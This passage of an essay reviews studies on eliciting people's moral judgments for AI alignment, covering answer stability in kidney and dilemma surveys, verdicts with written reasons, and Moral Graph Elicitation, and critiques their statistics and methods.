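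Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran a third round with 241 of their participants. Those who had crossed the midpoint on a dilemma had about five times the odds of crossing it again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the crossings. The researchers conclude that most of the changes didn't persist and most didn't come from reasons.

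The self-reports support the second part of this, as far as people can tell why they changed. The first part seems too strong. The published odds imply, very roughly, that a third of the crossings were followed by another, which is fewer than the half that chance alone would produce. Some of the people who didn't cross again may have moved to "neither", which doesn't count as a crossing, but others may have changed their minds for good.

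In the kidney data, a person's models from two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). Random slips wouldn't produce that pattern. Keswani and colleagues also found that about half of their participants came to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. These participants may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired. A researcher should trust the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second, but the choices alone don't show which case applies.

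Another 153 people were unsteady in both their answers and their fitted models. They kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one. Models of these people had an error rate on the hidden answers 16 percentage points higher than models of the steadiest group. For three of the four sessions that the researchers used as a starting point, the error rate also rose by a few points over time. A single accuracy figure for everyone would hide that the rule represents some people much better than others.

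Pooling many people's answers averages out slips, but it can't give anyone a settled view. On one controversial pair, people chose the first patient 52.9% of the time, and Boerstler and colleagues warn that unstable answers make this majority uncertain. The small sample is at least as big a problem, because with 52 people the standard error is about five points, too large to identify a narrow majority even if the answers were stable.

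### What else to ask for

Better checks can show that information is missing, but they don't supply it. The table lists five kinds that a researcher could add.

| Information | What it recovers | Cost | New source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave which answer | Whether individuals have cycles, and whether the same people always lose | Data that could identify people | The choice of groups |
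| Several answers per person | Error rates, and how far people disagree | Longer surveys and dropouts | Fatigue, and the kind of person who stays |
| Ratings or trade-offs | How much better one outcome is | Harder questions | Different uses of the scale |
| Written reasons | The principle behind a choice | Reading and coding the text | Reasons people invent afterwards |
| Principles stated directly | Principles about the whole rule, and features that never varied | Making vague statements precise | Ideals that people don't act on |

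If researchers know who gave each answer, they can fit several rules instead of one. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) describe a society by a few sets of weights and assign each person to one of them. They look for sets that match their members' answers and differ clearly from each other. Giving everyone their own set would match the answers best, but it would not show what people share.

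They also have people compare options one value at a time. In a kidney survey, this might mean asking which of two allocations is fairer, separately from which is better. The method assumes that people broadly agree on these narrower questions and differ only in how much each value matters to them. That is plausible for choosing train routes, the researchers' test case, but less so for allocating kidneys, where people disagree even about why a long wait should count.

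Getting several answers from each person over several days is difficult. Of the 1,410 people in the study by Keswani and colleagues, 404 gave valid answers in three or more sessions and 132 in all five. Each session took about 22 minutes. People who come back that often may be unusually patient or interested in the subject, and judging hundreds of patients may change how they judge.

Ratings show how strong a judgment is, but some change within a week. In the sacrificial dilemmas, the ratings that changed moved by 1.9 points on average. It may be safer to ask for trade-offs, such as how many extra years of life would make someone choose the other patient. The answer is in a unit with a clear meaning, though it still doesn't show how one person's concern compares with another's.

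People can also state their principles directly, which is the only practical way to learn about a feature that never varied in the survey. But their statements don't always match their choices. At the end of the repeated kidney study, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these ratings and the fitted weights was largest among people with steady answers, though the difference between groups was only just significant. These people seemed to use only a few features but said that more mattered. They may have misjudged how they were choosing, in which case a hospital's rule should arguably follow their choices. But if they were describing how they thought the decision ought to work, the rule should arguably follow their statements instead.

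### Verdicts with reasons attached

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) collected 51,776 verdicts on 1,618 real dilemmas from the forum that *Scruples* also used. Each verdict comes with the person's reason for it. Because each verdict is about a single act, it shows whether the person finds that act acceptable, which a comparison does not show.

In one dilemma, someone with two children could afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but doesn't want to. One person thinks refusing is right because the children come first. Another thinks it is wrong because family comes first, and a third thinks it is wrong because helping would set the children a good example. The last two give the same verdict, but they might disagree if the children were too young to notice.

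The researchers extracted 3,783 different descriptions of values from reasons written by people and by language models, then sorted them into 60 values with the help of a language model and five human annotators. The ten values people mentioned most made up 35% of their mentions. Among ten language models, including GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, the top ten made up 82%. The models' verdicts were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed, but much further away when people were divided. A researcher who uses a language model to summarise people's reasons should therefore check that the summary keeps the less common ones.

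These data have problems of their own. Commenters chose which posts to answer, and they gave their reasons in public, perhaps partly to persuade. They also responded to the original posts, while the dataset contains versions that a language model rewrote to remove traces of the forum. Readers of the two versions gave similar answers to questions about the main facts, but a change of tone can alter a verdict even when the facts stay the same. The researchers then kept only the 7.2% of rewritten posts that no longer resembled the forum's style, which is unlikely to be a random selection. The paper reports that 63% of the verdicts went against the narrator and 27% in the narrator's favour. Only two verdicts were possible, so the figures should add up to 100%, and at least one must be wrong.

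### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to collect principles that are more precise than slogans. They tested their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, on 500 Americans representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. The questions were about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and the weapons used by the January 6 rioters.

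GPT-4 then interviewed the person about what a chatbot should pay attention to when answering, and summarised the result on a "values card". The card should leave out anything that is only a means to an end. If someone is choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, the chance of an intimate conversation may reflect a value, but the restaurant being open doesn't.

GPT-4 then wrote stories in which a character moves from one card's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the character had become wiser. The researchers defined a new value as wiser than an old one in some context if a person who learns to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one there, for instance because the new value balances the old concern with something else that matters. If a majority agreed that the character had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the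 old value to the new one. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the winning value for each context, they used PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links that point to them.

The interviews collect much more than a comparison does, but the graph comes from pairwise judgments and majority votes, so it can contain cycles. The researchers found one small cycle and ignored its arrows. They have no general solution to cycles and suggest separate models for different people, or an ordinary vote. Finding only one cycle is weak evidence that cycles are rare, because the arrows cover fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of 85 values, so most cycles could not have appeared.

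Each arrow also rests on few votes. If 500 people judge three stories each, their 1,500 judgments come to at most 15 per arrow on average. PageRank can then make the ranking depend heavily on one arrow. Suppose majorities find value A wiser than each of three others, and a majority also finds value D wiser than A. D comes first because it inherits A's support, even though only one comparison favours it. Klingefjord and colleagues intend this, and compare it to finding the best candidate for a job by following a chain of referrals. It works well if "wiser" is transitive and the vote between A and D was clear. If that vote was eight to seven, one person may have decided which value came first.

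Each story also supports the direction its character moves in, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Showing half of the participants a story in which the character moves the opposite way would measure how much of the agreement comes from the storytelling.

The trial's results are encouraging but mostly rest on what participants thought of the process. About 89% felt well represented. The method scored higher on such questions than Collective Constitutional AI, in which people write and vote on short statements such as "The AI should always do the right thing". The researchers also report that "Informed Autonomy", the value named most often by women who had considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank order as more votes came in but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. They see this as a sign that the method finds expertise without anyone appointing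 experts, though the evidence is limited to one value on one question.

To check whether values carry over to new situations, the researchers asked participants which cards would be wise to apply to the question each had chosen. Participants picked 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of those written for the other two questions. But the program had already selected cards that were popular or new and close in theme to the participant's own, so participants were unlikely to see cards that plainly didn't fit.

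The main text reports that 89% of people thought their value had a fair position in the graph. An appendix describes what seems to be the same figure as the share who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, which is a much stronger claim. The difference matters in the paper's example of an ideological answer, where one participant began by writing that the girl would be committing murder. The interview led to a card about faith, and the winning value in that part of the graph is "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which the chatbot should consider the girl's personal relationship with her faith. The researchers regard this as getting past ideology to the value underneath, but the winning value leaves out the participant's moral judgment about abortion.
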